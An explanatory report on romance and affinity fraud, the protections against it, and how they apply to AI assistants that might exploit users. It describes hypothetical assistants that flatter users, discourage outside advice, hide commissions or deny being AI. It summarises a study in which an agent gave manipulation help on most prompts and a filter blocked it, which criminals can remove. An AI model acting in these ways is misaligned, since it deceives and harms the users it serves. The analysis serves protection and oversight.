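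The harmless conversations, however, were easy to tell from scams. Most came from general collections of human dialogue, and half had eight messages or fewer. The researchers wrote only 15 to resemble scams, such as a legitimate fraud alert from a bank. A harder test would compare fraudulent courtships with real long-distance ones.

In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can tell when a fraudster is about to ask for money. They reconstructed 11,573 scam conversations from reports to the Better Business Bureau and had models predict when the final stage was about to begin. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, BERT, a small language model that they trained on these conversations, scored 83.4. Just counting the rounds of conversation scored 77.6, and four large general-purpose models without special training scored between 63.3 and 69.9.

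When Sun and colleagues allowed false alarms at 10% of the earlier points in a conversation, BERT's warning came about 1.5 turns before the final stage. That might be enough to interrupt a payment, but not to prevent months of attachment. The conversations also averaged fewer than four rounds, because the researchers kept only exchanges that contained a recognisable persuasion technique, a rule that would exclude most of the friendly talk in a romance fraud.

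*Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* tests a system that labels excerpts by stage of the fraud. The system correctly labelled 43 of 58 excerpts about grooming but only 8 of 28 about the most important moment, the first request for money. All 20 mistakes placed the request in the next stage, when the fraudster keeps asking. The system had recognised the fraud but could not tell from a single excerpt whether the victim had paid before. This error hardly matters for a warning. However, the test gives no false-alarm rate because all 152 excerpts concerned frauds.

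### Signs that AI has weakened

In *Research reveals online romance scammers' tactics, and how to defend against them*, Wang (2023) advised people to watch for poor spelling and grammar and to search for a suitor's photographs online. Both checks have since lost much of their value. Workers in scam compounds now polish their messages with ChatGPT, and the software in Gressel and colleagues' experiment added small typing errors to make its agent seem human, so the quality of the English is weak evidence either way. An image search can find the owner of a stolen photograph but can't trace an AI-generated face to a real person.

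Refusing a video call is still suspicious. Accepting one is no longer reassuring, because scam compounds can fake a short call with face-swapping software.

The warning signs most likely to carry over to an assistant are those the fraud cannot work without. The fraudster has to receive the money and keep anyone who might expose the story from checking it. Urgency is less essential, since a patient fraudster can let the target feel that investing was their own idea. A service that charges for the conversation itself, as the AI dating apps did, may not even need to ask openly for money.

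### The same signs in an assistant

| Sign | What an ordinary assistant does | What would be more telling |
|---|---|---|
| Fast intimacy | Replies warmly at any hour and recalls personal details | Claims to love or need the user, or becomes warmer when the user spends |
| Striking similarity | Adapts its tone and examples | Claims to share the user's faith, bereavement or childhood |
| Move to a private channel | Talks in private from the start | Asks the user to pay or continue outside the service |
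| Secrecy | Gives normal privacy advice | Suggests hiding a purchase from family |
| Separation from friends and advisers | Answers questions that a friend might have answered | Discourages outside advice, or keeps leaving it out |
| Identity that nobody can check | Presents itself as AI | Denies being AI, or conceals a commission |
| Urgency | Mentions real deadlines | Invents a deadline or presses for payment before the user can check |
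| Request for money | Recommends products when asked | Favours products that pay the deployer |
| Hurt or blame when doubted | Apologises or gives way | Replies with hurt or blame when the user doubts it or wants to leave |

Within a few weeks, Doreen Pike's assistant would be warm, constantly available and good at remembering details about her family, whether it was serving her or exploiting her. These features are therefore almost useless for telling which it is doing. A detector trained on romance fraud might still flag them, because they would be unusual in a stranger.

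Discouraging outside advice is a more informative warning sign, because it seldom helps the user. If Doreen says she will ask her son about an annuity, a good assistant might suggest questions for him to consider. An assistant that told her he would only worry, and that she understood the product well enough, would be steering her away from the person most likely to object. But someone with a violent partner may need to keep a conversation secret, and someone whose friend is promoting a Ponzi scheme should ignore the friend's advice.

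A single remark is weak evidence, and an omission is even harder to notice. Doreen cannot see that her assistant has failed to mention a free adviser. Someone would have to compare many of its replies with an independent adviser's answers to the same questions. Steering towards a profitable product is also hard to detect, because the conversation does not show who receives a commission. The two strongest warning signs are therefore hard for either the user or software reading the conversation to confirm.

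*CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation by language models, tries to detect gradual influence by comparing the user's position at the start of a conversation with their position at the end. This can reveal a change that no single message would explain. A large shift is a reason to check who gained from it, because good advice also changes minds. For example, if a user starts out wanting an annuity and has doubts after learning about the fees, the assistant has probably helped them.

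### How often an alarm would be right

Even a fairly accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms if exploitation were rare. Take 100,000 conversations with an assistant, of which 1 in 1,000, or 100, are exploitative. A detector that catches 90% of these raises 90 correct alarms. If it also flags 2% of the other 99,900, it raises 1,998 false ones. The share of alarms that are right is:

90 / (90 + 1,998) = 4.3%

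These numbers are invented, but the rate of 1 in 1,000 is close to a published one. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in one conversation in 1,300. Their figure measures potential harm, and nobody knows the true rate of exploitation.

The share of a detector's alarms that are right depends heavily on how common scams are. In the second test of the detector that Adnan and colleagues built, 96.9% of alarms were right, but 46% of the conversations were scams. With the same error rates and only 1 scam in 1,000 conversations, about 3.6% of alarms would be right. That figure is uncertain because they estimated the false-alarm rate from only 150 harmless conversations, and anything from about 1% to 9% would be consistent with their results.

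A warning that an assistant may be manipulating its user would therefore usually be wrong. If Doreen had one harmless conversation a day, the hypothetical detector would give her about seven false warnings a year, and she would probably learn to dismiss them. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) tested a different kind of help, in which a model predicts what a scammer would say next so the user can compare the prediction with the real message. This helped people spot scams, but those most at risk were often the least receptive to help from AI.

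An alarm that is right 4% of the time can justify a mild response, such as a neutral question or a closer check, but not freezing an account or accusing a company. For half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than one harmless conversation in 1,000. Checking the alarms with a second detector that has the same error rates could raise the share that are right to 67%, but the two together would catch 81 of the 100 exploitative conversations instead of 90. This assumes that their errors are unrelated. In practice, both would often wrongly flag the same warm but harmless conversations.

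Checking only conversations where the user is about to pay for something would help more if exploitation is concentrated there. If 1 in 50 of those conversations were exploitative, 48% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. But limiting checks this way would miss flattery, bad advice and growing dependence that never led to a purchase.

A detector too unreliable to warn individuals could still help a company compare two versions of an assistant. Over a million conversations, a version that exploited users in 1 in 1,000 would produce about 20,900 alarms, and a version that did so in 2 in 1,000 would produce about 21,800. Chance alone would rarely cause a gap that large. But the comparison works only if both versions have the same false-alarm rate, and a friendlier version might set off more alarms without exploiting anyone.

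## What has protected fraud victims, and how well

Banks, regulators and police also have to act on uncertain signs. They teach people about fraud before it starts, question or delay suspicious payments, write to people who seem to be sending money to fraudsters, and make banks refund losses. Teaching people about fraud has the best experimental support, but mainly against investment fraud. The evidence on romance fraud comes mostly from case reviews and official counts, which seldom show what would have happened without these measures.

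### Lessons that fade

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, randomly assigned 1,976 US adults to watch a three-minute video, read the same information, or receive no lesson. The lesson described five techniques: promises of enormous returns, claims of expertise, claims that similar people have already invested, urgency, and gifts that create a sense of obligation. Participants then rated how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers, adapted from real ones, and a genuine offer from a large brokerage firm. Half of those who received a lesson got a reminder three months later, and everyone rated offers again after six months.

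| Average interest in investing (1–10) | Fraudulent offers, same day | Genuine offer, same day | Fraudulent offers, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No lesson** | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| **Text, no reminder** | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| **Video, no reminder** | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| **Lesson and reminder** | – | – | 5.2 |

At first, the lessons reduced interest in the fraudulent offers by about 40% and had much less effect on interest in the genuine ones, so people had become better at telling the offers apart, not just more afraid of investing. Six months later, the effect remained only among people who had received the reminder. Their interest was still 9.5% lower than that of people who had no lesson, but even they found the fraudulent offers more attractive than the genuine ones.

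The reminder mainly helped people who did well on tests of reasoning and financial knowledge. Among the third of participants with the lowest reasoning scores, those who had only read the text were later less likely than those who had been taught nothing to expect a loss from the fraudulent offers. Burke and colleagues point out that financially sophisticated people are more likely to invest, so helping them may still prevent large losses. That is less reassuring for affinity fraud, in which a friend at church may recruit people who have never invested.

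The participants risked no money and judged offers from strangers. Someone who has learned to distrust a stranger's promise of huge returns may not apply the lesson to a fiancé. More specific warnings can help for a while. Burke and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Scheibe and others in which callers warned past fraud victims about particular scams. Two to four weeks later, the victims were better at resisting telephone fraud, especially the type they had been warned about.

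*Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports a newer experiment with very small businesses in Nigeria. Well-timed lessons about fraudsters who impersonate financial companies improved participants' knowledge and increased their trust in digital financial services. Unlike a small business owner, who can call the real company to check a message, the target of a romance fraud has no independent source to ask about an invented person.

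### Warnings at the moment of payment

A bank usually learns of a romance fraud only when the victim starts to pay. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, reviewed 60 confirmed cases at six firms, with losses from £100 to £428,249. According to the FCA's *Combating romance fraud* (2025), victims gave the firm a misleading explanation in 42% of cases, often under the fraudster's influence. One victim supplied fabricated documents to justify a payment.

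On-screen warnings have the same weakness, because customers have to recognise their own situation in them. UK banks also check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. This check could expose a false identity, but not if the fraudster has already explained that the account belongs to a colleague. In one case, a customer made 15 international payments totalling £190,000 at a branch and said they were for property. Staff did not ask for documents or question why the money was going to accounts in different names.

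Another customer was more open and told staff that a partner in the military could accept only cryptocurrency sent to Iraq. Staff saw screenshots of the conversations and approved the payment anyway. They spoke to this customer four times without identifying the fraud. A firm that relied heavily on scripted chat messages had poor outcomes in nearly all the cases the FCA examined. The review shows how warnings fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they succeed because every case in it involved a loss.

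Banks can also miss fraud that is spread over many small payments. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, gives an average of 9.7 payments per romance fraud case in 2025, the most of any type of fraud it tracks. The payments averaged about £640 each. One victim in the FCA review made 403 payments in a year and lost more than £72,000, or about £180 per payment. Once a bank's software treats a recipient as trusted, it is less likely to flag later payments.

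### Delays and human contact

A delay gives staff time to speak to the customer before the money leaves. In another case from the FCA review, a customer tried to pay the same new recipient five times in one day. The bank's software held the last two payments for a person to check, which prevented further losses. Since October 2024, UK law has allowed banks to delay a payment for up to four business days in total if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

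Such a delay would probably help most against an invented emergency. Fiona, one of Whitty's interviewees, paid over a single weekend, which a four-day delay would have outlasted. The delay would help less against a fraudster willing to wait a year before asking for money.

A UK bank that suspects a customer is about to pay a fraudster can also call the police under a scheme called the Banking Protocol. Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* credits the scheme with stopping £54.7 million of branch transfers that year. Victims may not have kept all of that money, because a customer who still believes the fraudster may try another bank. Firms told the FCA that the scheme does not always work if the police cannot persuade the customer either.

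In the United States, FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, requires firms to make reasonable efforts to obtain the name of a trusted contact, someone the firm may alert if it suspects exploitation. Customers can decline to name anyone. Another FINRA rule lets firms place a temporary hold on suspicious withdrawals by customers aged 65 or over, or by younger adults whose impairments prevent them from protecting their own interests. After a 2022 amendment, a hold could last up to 55 business days if the firm reported the case to the authorities. This gives firms much longer to investigate than the UK's four days, but the rule doesn't require them to place a hold.

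### Letters from the police

Project Sunbird in Western Australia looks for fraud victims who have not complained. Police search financial records for transfers to Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo. According to WA ScamNet's *Operation/Project Sunbird*, analysts then remove legitimate transfers, such as business payments and money that African residents send to relatives. The police and the state's consumer protection agency send each remaining sender a letter, addressed to the household, warning of a possible scam. People who keep sending money receive a second letter addressed to them by name.

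WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review* reports that 78% of people stopped sending money to these countries in the three months after the first letter, but some later started again, lowering the figure to 72%. The second letter initially stopped 62% of recipients, but only 50% stayed stopped. If the two final rates applied to the same 100 people, 14 would still be sending money after both letters. Australia's national consumer regulator, the ACCC, sent almost 1,500 similar letters in 2014, and about 60% of recipients stopped for at least six weeks.

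These results are encouraging for something as cheap as a letter, but neither project had a comparison group. Some people would have stopped anyway because they had run out of money or discovered the fraud. Delaying a randomly chosen half of the letters by a few months would have shown how many.

People may also have kept paying by other routes. Cross (2016), in *Fraudsters change tactics as a crackdown cuts some losses*, supports the project but notes that it tracks transfers to only five countries. Fraudsters had begun asking victims to send money to other countries or to Australian bank accounts, from which helpers moved it abroad. Some victims found an Australian account more reassuring. Reported losses to relationship fraud in the state fell by 55% in 2015, to A$4.9 million, but Cross warns that a few very large losses can greatly change such totals.

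### Making banks pay

Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so firms now have a financial reason to stop fraudsters from using their accounts. Firms can refuse a claim if the customer took too little care, unless a vulnerability made the fraud harder for them to avoid. In June 2026, Seers reported for Reuters that the UK was still the only country to require such refunds.

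The Payment Systems Regulator, or PSR (2026), reports that victims got back 88% of the money in eligible claims closed by March 2026. That figure excludes claims that firms had judged ineligible. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, uses a broader measure that can be compared over time. It estimates that firms refunded 65% of losses after the rules took effect, up from 54% before.

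UK Finance reports that romance fraud victims recovered 67% of their losses in 2025. Its figures imply that they recovered about 63% in 2023, when many banks followed a voluntary refund code, up from 37% in 2020. The mandatory refund rules may therefore have added little for these victims, although some claims closed in 2025 were for earlier payments.

Refunds could also reduce fraud by giving firms a reason to prevent it. Frontier Economics estimates that losses from domestic bank transfer fraud were 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, a fall of about £73 million a year. Firms with the highest fraud rates improved most. Some of that improvement may be regression to the mean, since a firm often does better after an unusually bad period anyway. But firms said in interviews that the prospect of paying refunds had led them to invest in stronger controls.

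UK Finance's figures seem to show the opposite. They show losses rising by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a further 22% year-on-year rise in the first half of 2026. The main difference is that UK Finance counts a fraud when the firm closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the payment is made. Investment fraud victims may take 18 months on average to report a loss, according to data from Refundee, which represents victims. With that delay, many claims closed in early 2026 would concern payments from the second half of 2024, around the time the rules began. This explanation will become less convincing if the total keeps rising.

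Frontier Economics compared only frauds that victims had reported within six months. Its estimate is therefore least informative about romance and investment fraud, which people are slow to recognise.

The rules also leave important gaps for victims of romance-baiting because they exclude international transfers and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Losses through international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. Fraudsters may have moved to payments that the rules don't cover, although cryptocurrency fraud was already growing before they took effect. Frontier Economics estimates that the net effect of the policies is between a cost of £4 million and a benefit of £8 million a year, after allowing for the rise in international fraud and for losses that victims had not yet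 reported. It considers a benefit more likely, since fraud would probably have grown without the policies.

The PSR sees no sign that the prospect of a refund has made people significantly more careless, as critics feared it would, and firms have rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care. This evidence is weak. Firms find the standard of care hard to apply, and a January 2025 survey found that only 24% of consumers knew about the policy. People who don't know about the refund are unlikely to take more risks because of it.

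UK Finance objects that only banks pay refunds, although most scams begin online or by telephone. In the FCA review, 85% of the romance frauds began on online platforms. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in 2025, allows the government to require banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with large fines for failure. Victims can seek compensation from a company that broke these requirements, but they have no automatic right to a refund. The requirements apply to an industry only after the government designates it, so results comparable to the UK's will take longer to appear.

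### Checking a member of one's own group

Refunds are a poor safeguard against affinity fraud, even if victims pay by bank transfer. UK customers must claim within 13 months of a payment, while the median Ponzi scheme in the US study by Deason and colleagues lasted 3.1 years. An early investor who received regular returns might have no reason to claim until long after the deadline.

People would do better to check the promoter before investing. The SEC's *Investor Alert* advises people to research both the promoter and the investment, however trustworthy the person recommending it seems. Free public databases list registered brokers and advisers in the United States. Searching them might have raised questions in the Toms River case, in which the SEC alleges that two paid recruiters broke broker registration rules. But registration doesn't prove honesty. Bernard Madoff had registered his firm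 with the SEC before his scheme collapsed.

People seldom run a background check on someone they sing with every week. Outreach through community leaders is meant to solve this by spreading warnings through the same relationships that promoters exploit. The SEC publishes its alert in five languages besides English, including Vietnamese and Creole, and offers a separate guide to stopping affinity fraud in a community. A minister could tell the whole congregation to check every investment, including any he recommends himself, so that checking would seem less like accusing a friend.

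Warnings have to reach a congregation before the promoter does, because a minister who has already invested may vouch for the scheme. No trial seems to have tested this kind of outreach. Researchers could randomly choose which congregations receive a talk and then count how many members look up a fictional adviser.

### Why people refuse help

Many protections depend on the victim's cooperation, which is hardest to get while the relationship lasts. Victims often miss the relationship more than the money, and in one of the studies reviewed in *Mapping Romance Fraud Research*, many compared losing it to a death. A bank employee who tells a customer that their fiancé doesn't exist is therefore asking them to accept a similar loss on a stranger's word.

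Shame also makes it harder for victims to accept help, especially since some people, including police officers, have called them greedy or stupid. Criticism may drive a victim back to the fraudster, the one person who still seems kind. A fraudster can also tell the victim in advance to expect warnings. If he has said that banks always make trouble over foreign transfers, a call from the bank will seem to confirm it.

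The approaches that worked in the FCA review helped customers reach their own conclusions. One employee shared accounts of other romance frauds, asked the customer to look for similarities, and called again later. By then the customer had confirmed the suspicion. Other staff helped customers search for the fraudster's photographs or check his story. One firm made 11 calls over six weeks. In Western Australia, police visited victims at home with proof of the fraud and real examples of the methods used against them. Victims probably find it easier to accept that a photograph shows someone else than to accept at once that the whole relationship was false.

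These are individual successes, and nobody seems to have compared the approaches in a trial. Some people keep paying no matter what anyone tells them. The Conversation's *How to tackle cyber crime before people even know they're a victim* describes people who kept sending money abroad after police had intervened.

Banks do not always act when relatives report a fraud. In one case, a victim's father told a branch about the fraud and his child's vulnerabilities, but the bank did nothing. The fraud continued for nearly 18 months and cost £121,000. Some firms said they could not act because the relative had no authority over the account. The FCA says that if there are signs of fraud or coercion, it may be appropriate to involve a relative or friend who has no formal authority, as long as the bank follows data protection law.

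### Overriding an adult's choice

Adults are free to give money to someone they love or to make a bad investment. A bank that blocks a payment overrides the customer's judgement, and it will sometimes be wrong, because some customers really do have a partner abroad who needs money for a hospital bill.

The usual answer is that fraud victims are not getting what they chose. Fiona chose to build a life in France with a man who loved her, not to give her savings to a criminal. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that a passer-by may pull back a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. This doesn't violate the man's liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain, Mill says, others should normally warn him and let him decide.

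Banks are usually in the second position, because they suspect fraud but can't be sure. This justifies warnings, questions and short delays more than lasting restrictions. A bank can release a delayed payment, but it often can't recover one that has reached a fraudster. Even a short delay can do harm if the hospital bill is real. More severe measures include blocking online banking, limiting daily transfers and preventing payments to new recipients. One firm in the FCA review closed a victim's account, but only after everything else had failed and it had considered the harm this might cause. The victim could still have opened an account elsewhere.

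Mill's argument is less helpful when a customer has seen the evidence and still wants to pay. She may have made an informed choice, or months of grooming may have left her unable to take the evidence seriously. A short conversation with the bank may not reveal which. Allowing longer holds based on age is also questionable. FINRA's rule covers everyone aged 65 or over, although older Americans are less likely than younger ones to report losing money to fraud.

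A trusted contact avoids part of the problem, because the customer decides in advance who may receive a warning. If Doreen Pike had a brokerage account, she could name her son before any fraudster contacted her. She might refuse because she doesn't want to burden him or fears he would use a false alarm to argue that she can't live alone. She could name a friend from the choir instead, but that would offer little protection if the friend had already invested with the same promoter.

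## Which protections carry over to conversational agents

A bank that delays a payment has little to gain from the fraud, and in the UK it may have to refund the loss. The company that runs an assistant's safeguards is often the same one that could profit from exploiting its users. Some protections are therefore weaker against exploitation by an assistant than against fraud, even when the technology works.

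| Protection | Criminal using an agent | Deployer with a conflict of interest | Faulty training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delays and spending limits** | Carry over if a bank or the victim's own agent applies them | Need an outside party to enforce them | Cap losses from purchases, but don't prevent bad advice |
| **Trusted contact** | Carries over if alerts cover payments | Fails if the deployer decides when to send alerts | Needs a separate system to raise the alert |
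| **Notice that the agent is an AI** | Would expose the fraud, but criminals will leave it out | Does little, because users already know | Does little, because users already know |
| **Limits on the profile** | Fail, because the criminal keeps the notes | Need outside checks | Help by removing clues about who is susceptible |
| **Filter for manipulative replies** | Works only on models that a company hosts | Needs outside checks | Carries over with changes |
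| **Legal duties** | Hard to enforce abroad | Carry over best | Work if the company is liable whatever it intended |

### Spending limits and trusted contacts

If Doreen Pike's assistant could spend only $50 per purchase and $200 a month, and had to wait a day before paying anyone new, a fraudster could not use it to take $40,000 from her. The limits would also cap what a badly trained assistant could spend, if her bank or card company enforces them and the assistant cannot change them. But Doreen could still make the transfer herself, and then only her bank's checks would protect her.

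The limits would not stop an assistant from choosing a supplier that costs $3 more a month and pays its developer a commission. Asking Doreen to confirm each purchase would not help much either if the assistant writes the description she approves. A better confirmation screen would take the price and the commission from the seller's records and show a cheaper alternative.

Some chatbots already have a version of the trusted contact that US brokers ask customers to name. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that lets an adult nominate one other adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, and OpenAI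 aims to finish each review within an hour. If the staff share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but does not include the chat.

Fraud does not trigger the feature, so it would not alert Doreen's son if she were about to send her savings to a man she had never met. False alarms would make it difficult to extend the feature to fraud. The hypothetical detector described earlier would raise 2,088 alarms per 100,000 conversations, nearly all of them false. At ten minutes each, staff would need about 350 hours to review them. Checking only large payments to new recipients would reduce the work.

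An alert about money might also embarrass Doreen more than she expected when she signed up, since it could reveal a relationship she had not told her son about. In the deployer case, the company is unlikely to alert him about its own sales, so the alert would have to come from someone else who can see the payments, such as her bank.

### Saying that the agent is an AI

Several US states require companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, operators must give notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. New York's companion law has required regular notices since November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, goes further. It requires a notice at the start of each interaction and at least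 every three hours, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). It also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks.

Notices like these would have ruined the business of the dating-app studio whose AI personas posed as real people. But the California law places the duty to show them on whoever makes the chatbot available to users, which in that case was the studio. A company willing to deceive customers from abroad will probably ignore it. The developer of the underlying model is easier to reach, and could train it to admit to being an AI whenever someone sincerely asks, whatever the operator's instructions. The models that Gressel and colleagues tested failed to do this.

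Doreen already knows that her assistant is an AI, so she would learn nothing new from a reminder every three hours. A disclosure that the assistant's developer earns $40 if she buys a particular alarm contract would be new to her and more useful, especially if it appeared beside the recommendation and not in the terms of service.

### Limits on what an assistant keeps

Yun and colleagues propose that any system that infers values should make the process "visible, bounded, and revocable". Users should be able to see what the system infers about them and, through them, about other people. In Doreen's case, this would include what her chats suggest about her son, although he would still have no say in it.

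Removing a single memory could change whether flattery or candour scores higher. In the earlier example of training on thumbs-up ratings, three clues in a user's profile were enough to favour flattery. If one of them expires, the other two raise the odds that the user is susceptible only 16-fold instead of 64-fold, which makes the probability about 25%. Flattery would then win approval about 45% of the time, compared with 60% for candour. Flattery would score higher again if the user repeated the missing fact.

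Automatic expiry suits notes about moods and temporary circumstances better than notes about lasting facts. Yun and colleagues warn that a system may record a student's exam stress as a permanent trait, and that the student may come to accept that label. A note that Doreen finds Sundays lonely could lapse after three months, but a note that she is allergic to penicillin should not.

Forgetting can make a model's answers worse. Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 cases in which a model needed a stored fact to answer well. Success on these was only weakly related to how often a model misused memories elsewhere. GPT-5.2 misused memories least, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using helpful ones. This suggests that a model can learn to avoid misusing memories without losing the ability to use helpful ones, though the researchers did not test memory expiry.

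A developer could also control which memories reach each conversation. Many assistants add the same list every time, so when Doreen asks how common falls are, the assistant also sees that she wants to stay in her own home. Supplying only relevant memories would make it somewhat less likely to tell her what she wants to hear. However, the system would sometimes choose the wrong memories, and her wish to stay at home is relevant if she asks about moving.

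Yun and colleagues also propose separating supportive content from suggestive content. If Doreen said that Sundays were hard, the assistant could reply kindly, while any product suggestion would appear separately, with a label, from a system without access to her remark. This would make it harder to time a sales pitch for when she felt low. But some replies, such as "You could ring your son", are hard to separate because they are both support and a suggestion.

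Yun and colleagues also want users to be able to read an assistant's reasoning and judge its intentions, but participants in their own study who read the reasoning could not tell whether it served their interests or a hidden aim. Written reasoning can also make harmful advice look kind, as it did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

Friction seems more promising because it makes users think before they accept an answer. Yun and colleagues suggest that an assistant give reasons for and against its conclusion, show how uncertain it is, link to the messages it relied on, or ask for the user's opinion first. If Doreen asked about an annuity, the assistant might ask what she would do if she needed the money in two years. The researchers accept that friction may not suit work tools. Companies may also dislike it, since an extra question gives customers a chance to change their minds.

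The study did not test these design proposals. A company could test a pause and a question by adding them before randomly chosen purchases, then asking customers a month later whether they regretted buying. None of the proposals would affect a criminal, who decides what information to keep about a target and has no reason to slow anyone down.

### A filter for manipulative replies

Ordinary moderation filters missed romance-baiting because each message seemed kind. In *Agentic Relationship Harm*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) designed a filter for manipulation in relationships. They wrote 110 prompts, half as manipulators and half as potential targets. In one, a manipulator asks for help making an urgent request for money "feel emotionally reasonable". In another, a target asks whether it is safe to move to a private app. An agent should refuse the manipulator and advise the target, so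 a filter that blocked every mention of secrecy or money would also block targets seeking advice.

The researchers tested an agent built with OpenClaw, software that people can run on their own computers. The agent used the small model Llama 3.2, with simulated tools and no internet access. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each reply from 0 to 3 for harmful help and for the risk of supporting a longer scheme, and noted tactics such as isolation or a false identity. The filter, called a gate, replaced a reply with a refusal if either score reached 2 or the second model found a high-risk tactic.

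Without protection, the agent gave harmful help on 38 of the 55 manipulative prompts (69%). A general instruction to behave safely reduced this only to 33 (60%). With the gate, the judge found no harmful replies. In another test with short conversation histories, the gate reduced harmful replies from 6 in 20 to none.

The gate's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the same judge was used to block replies and to score them as harmful. A check with another model, GPT-5.4, is better evidence, and it also found no harmful replies after the gate, compared with 36.4% without protection and 18.2% with the general instruction. The paper presents these as rates for manipulative prompts, but they seem to be shares of all 110 prompts, since other percentages in the same rows are impossible with only the 55 manipulative ones. If so, the rates for manipulative prompts were about 73%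 without protection and 36% with the general instruction.

Three annotators labelled 60 replies and agreed much less on whether a reply was harmful (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than on whether the agent had refused (0.90). A reply that helps someone keep a partner's attention can be ordinary advice or part of a fraud, depending on facts that the reply doesn't contain.

In the main test, the researchers also gave the gate labels identifying the prompts that came from manipulators, which a real system would have to identify itself. When they removed these labels, the gate blocked one reply to a possible target. The user had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to say that no one else understood them, and the agent had correctly explained the danger. A fraud victim needs an answer to this kind of question. The judges found nothing harmful in replies to 30 ordinary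 questions about relationships, but the researchers did not run the gate on those replies, so the result doesn't show how often the gate would block harmless advice.

A criminal who runs a model on their own computer can remove the gate, so it would mainly protect models that a company hosts. The gate also checks what an agent helps its user do to someone else, while protecting Doreen from her own assistant would need a filter that checks what the assistant says to her. Some of the same labels, such as isolation and pressure for money, would be useful there. But a filter that checks only the text would miss a hidden commission, and a company that profited from a tactic could switch the filter off.

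### Laws that mostly protect children

The laws that come closest to banning fraudsters' methods protect minors. Gluck lists eight techniques that Washington's law requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent. They include excessive praise, feigned distress when a child wants to leave, isolation from family and friends, encouragement to keep things from parents, and requests for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. Oregon's law, which also takes effect in January 2027, bars chatbots from making a child feel guilty for ending a conversation. Many of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues collected from companion apps would probably break these rules if the user were a child.

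New York passed a broader ban in 2026. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28. From January 1, 2027, companion chatbots may not use any of a dozen "unsafe" features with users under 18. These include flattery and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. The bill text published by the New York State Senate also covers encouraging users to keep the conversations secret, isolate themselves or avoid seeking help from professionals or suitable adults. The state attorney general can sue, and penalties may include damages and shutting down the chatbot.

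LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies will have to check users' ages. Gluck told Levy that several categories are too vague to show where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. A ban on flattery, for example, requires someone to decide when praise for a child's essay becomes excessive.

California's new chatbot law, signed on September 10, sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). Idaho and Nebraska also have companion chatbot laws (MultiState, *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026*, 2026).

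At 66, Doreen would get little from these laws beyond notices and help in a crisis, and she would get those only if her assistant counts as a companion. California and Washington define companions by what a system can do, and Gluck thinks their definitions may include general assistants. Oregon's narrower definition covers only systems that, among other things, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics.

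Extending all of Washington's list to adults would go too far. The list covers imitating a romantic partner, which some adults knowingly pay for. Gluck also notes that Oregon's limits on what chatbots may say to minors could already raise free speech concerns. There is a better case for protecting adults from chatbots that encourage isolation or present a purchase as necessary to keep a relationship. Few people would agree in advance to either tactic, and both are common in romance fraud.

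General consumer law already covers adults. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. The European Union's AI Act also protects adults. Since February 2025, it has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, if these materially distort behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Losing $40,000 would surely count as significant harm, but an assistant that cost each customer an extra $36 a year might not meet that threshold, even if it had a million customers. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen add that the ban may not apply to an agent that helps its user manipulate another person, because the agent does not manipulate the victim directly.

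### Who pays for the loss

California's 2025 law lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A minimum like this would solve one of Doreen's problems, since nobody would sue over $36. But the law's duties concern notices, self-harm and minors, so recommending an overpriced alarm contract to an adult would not break it.

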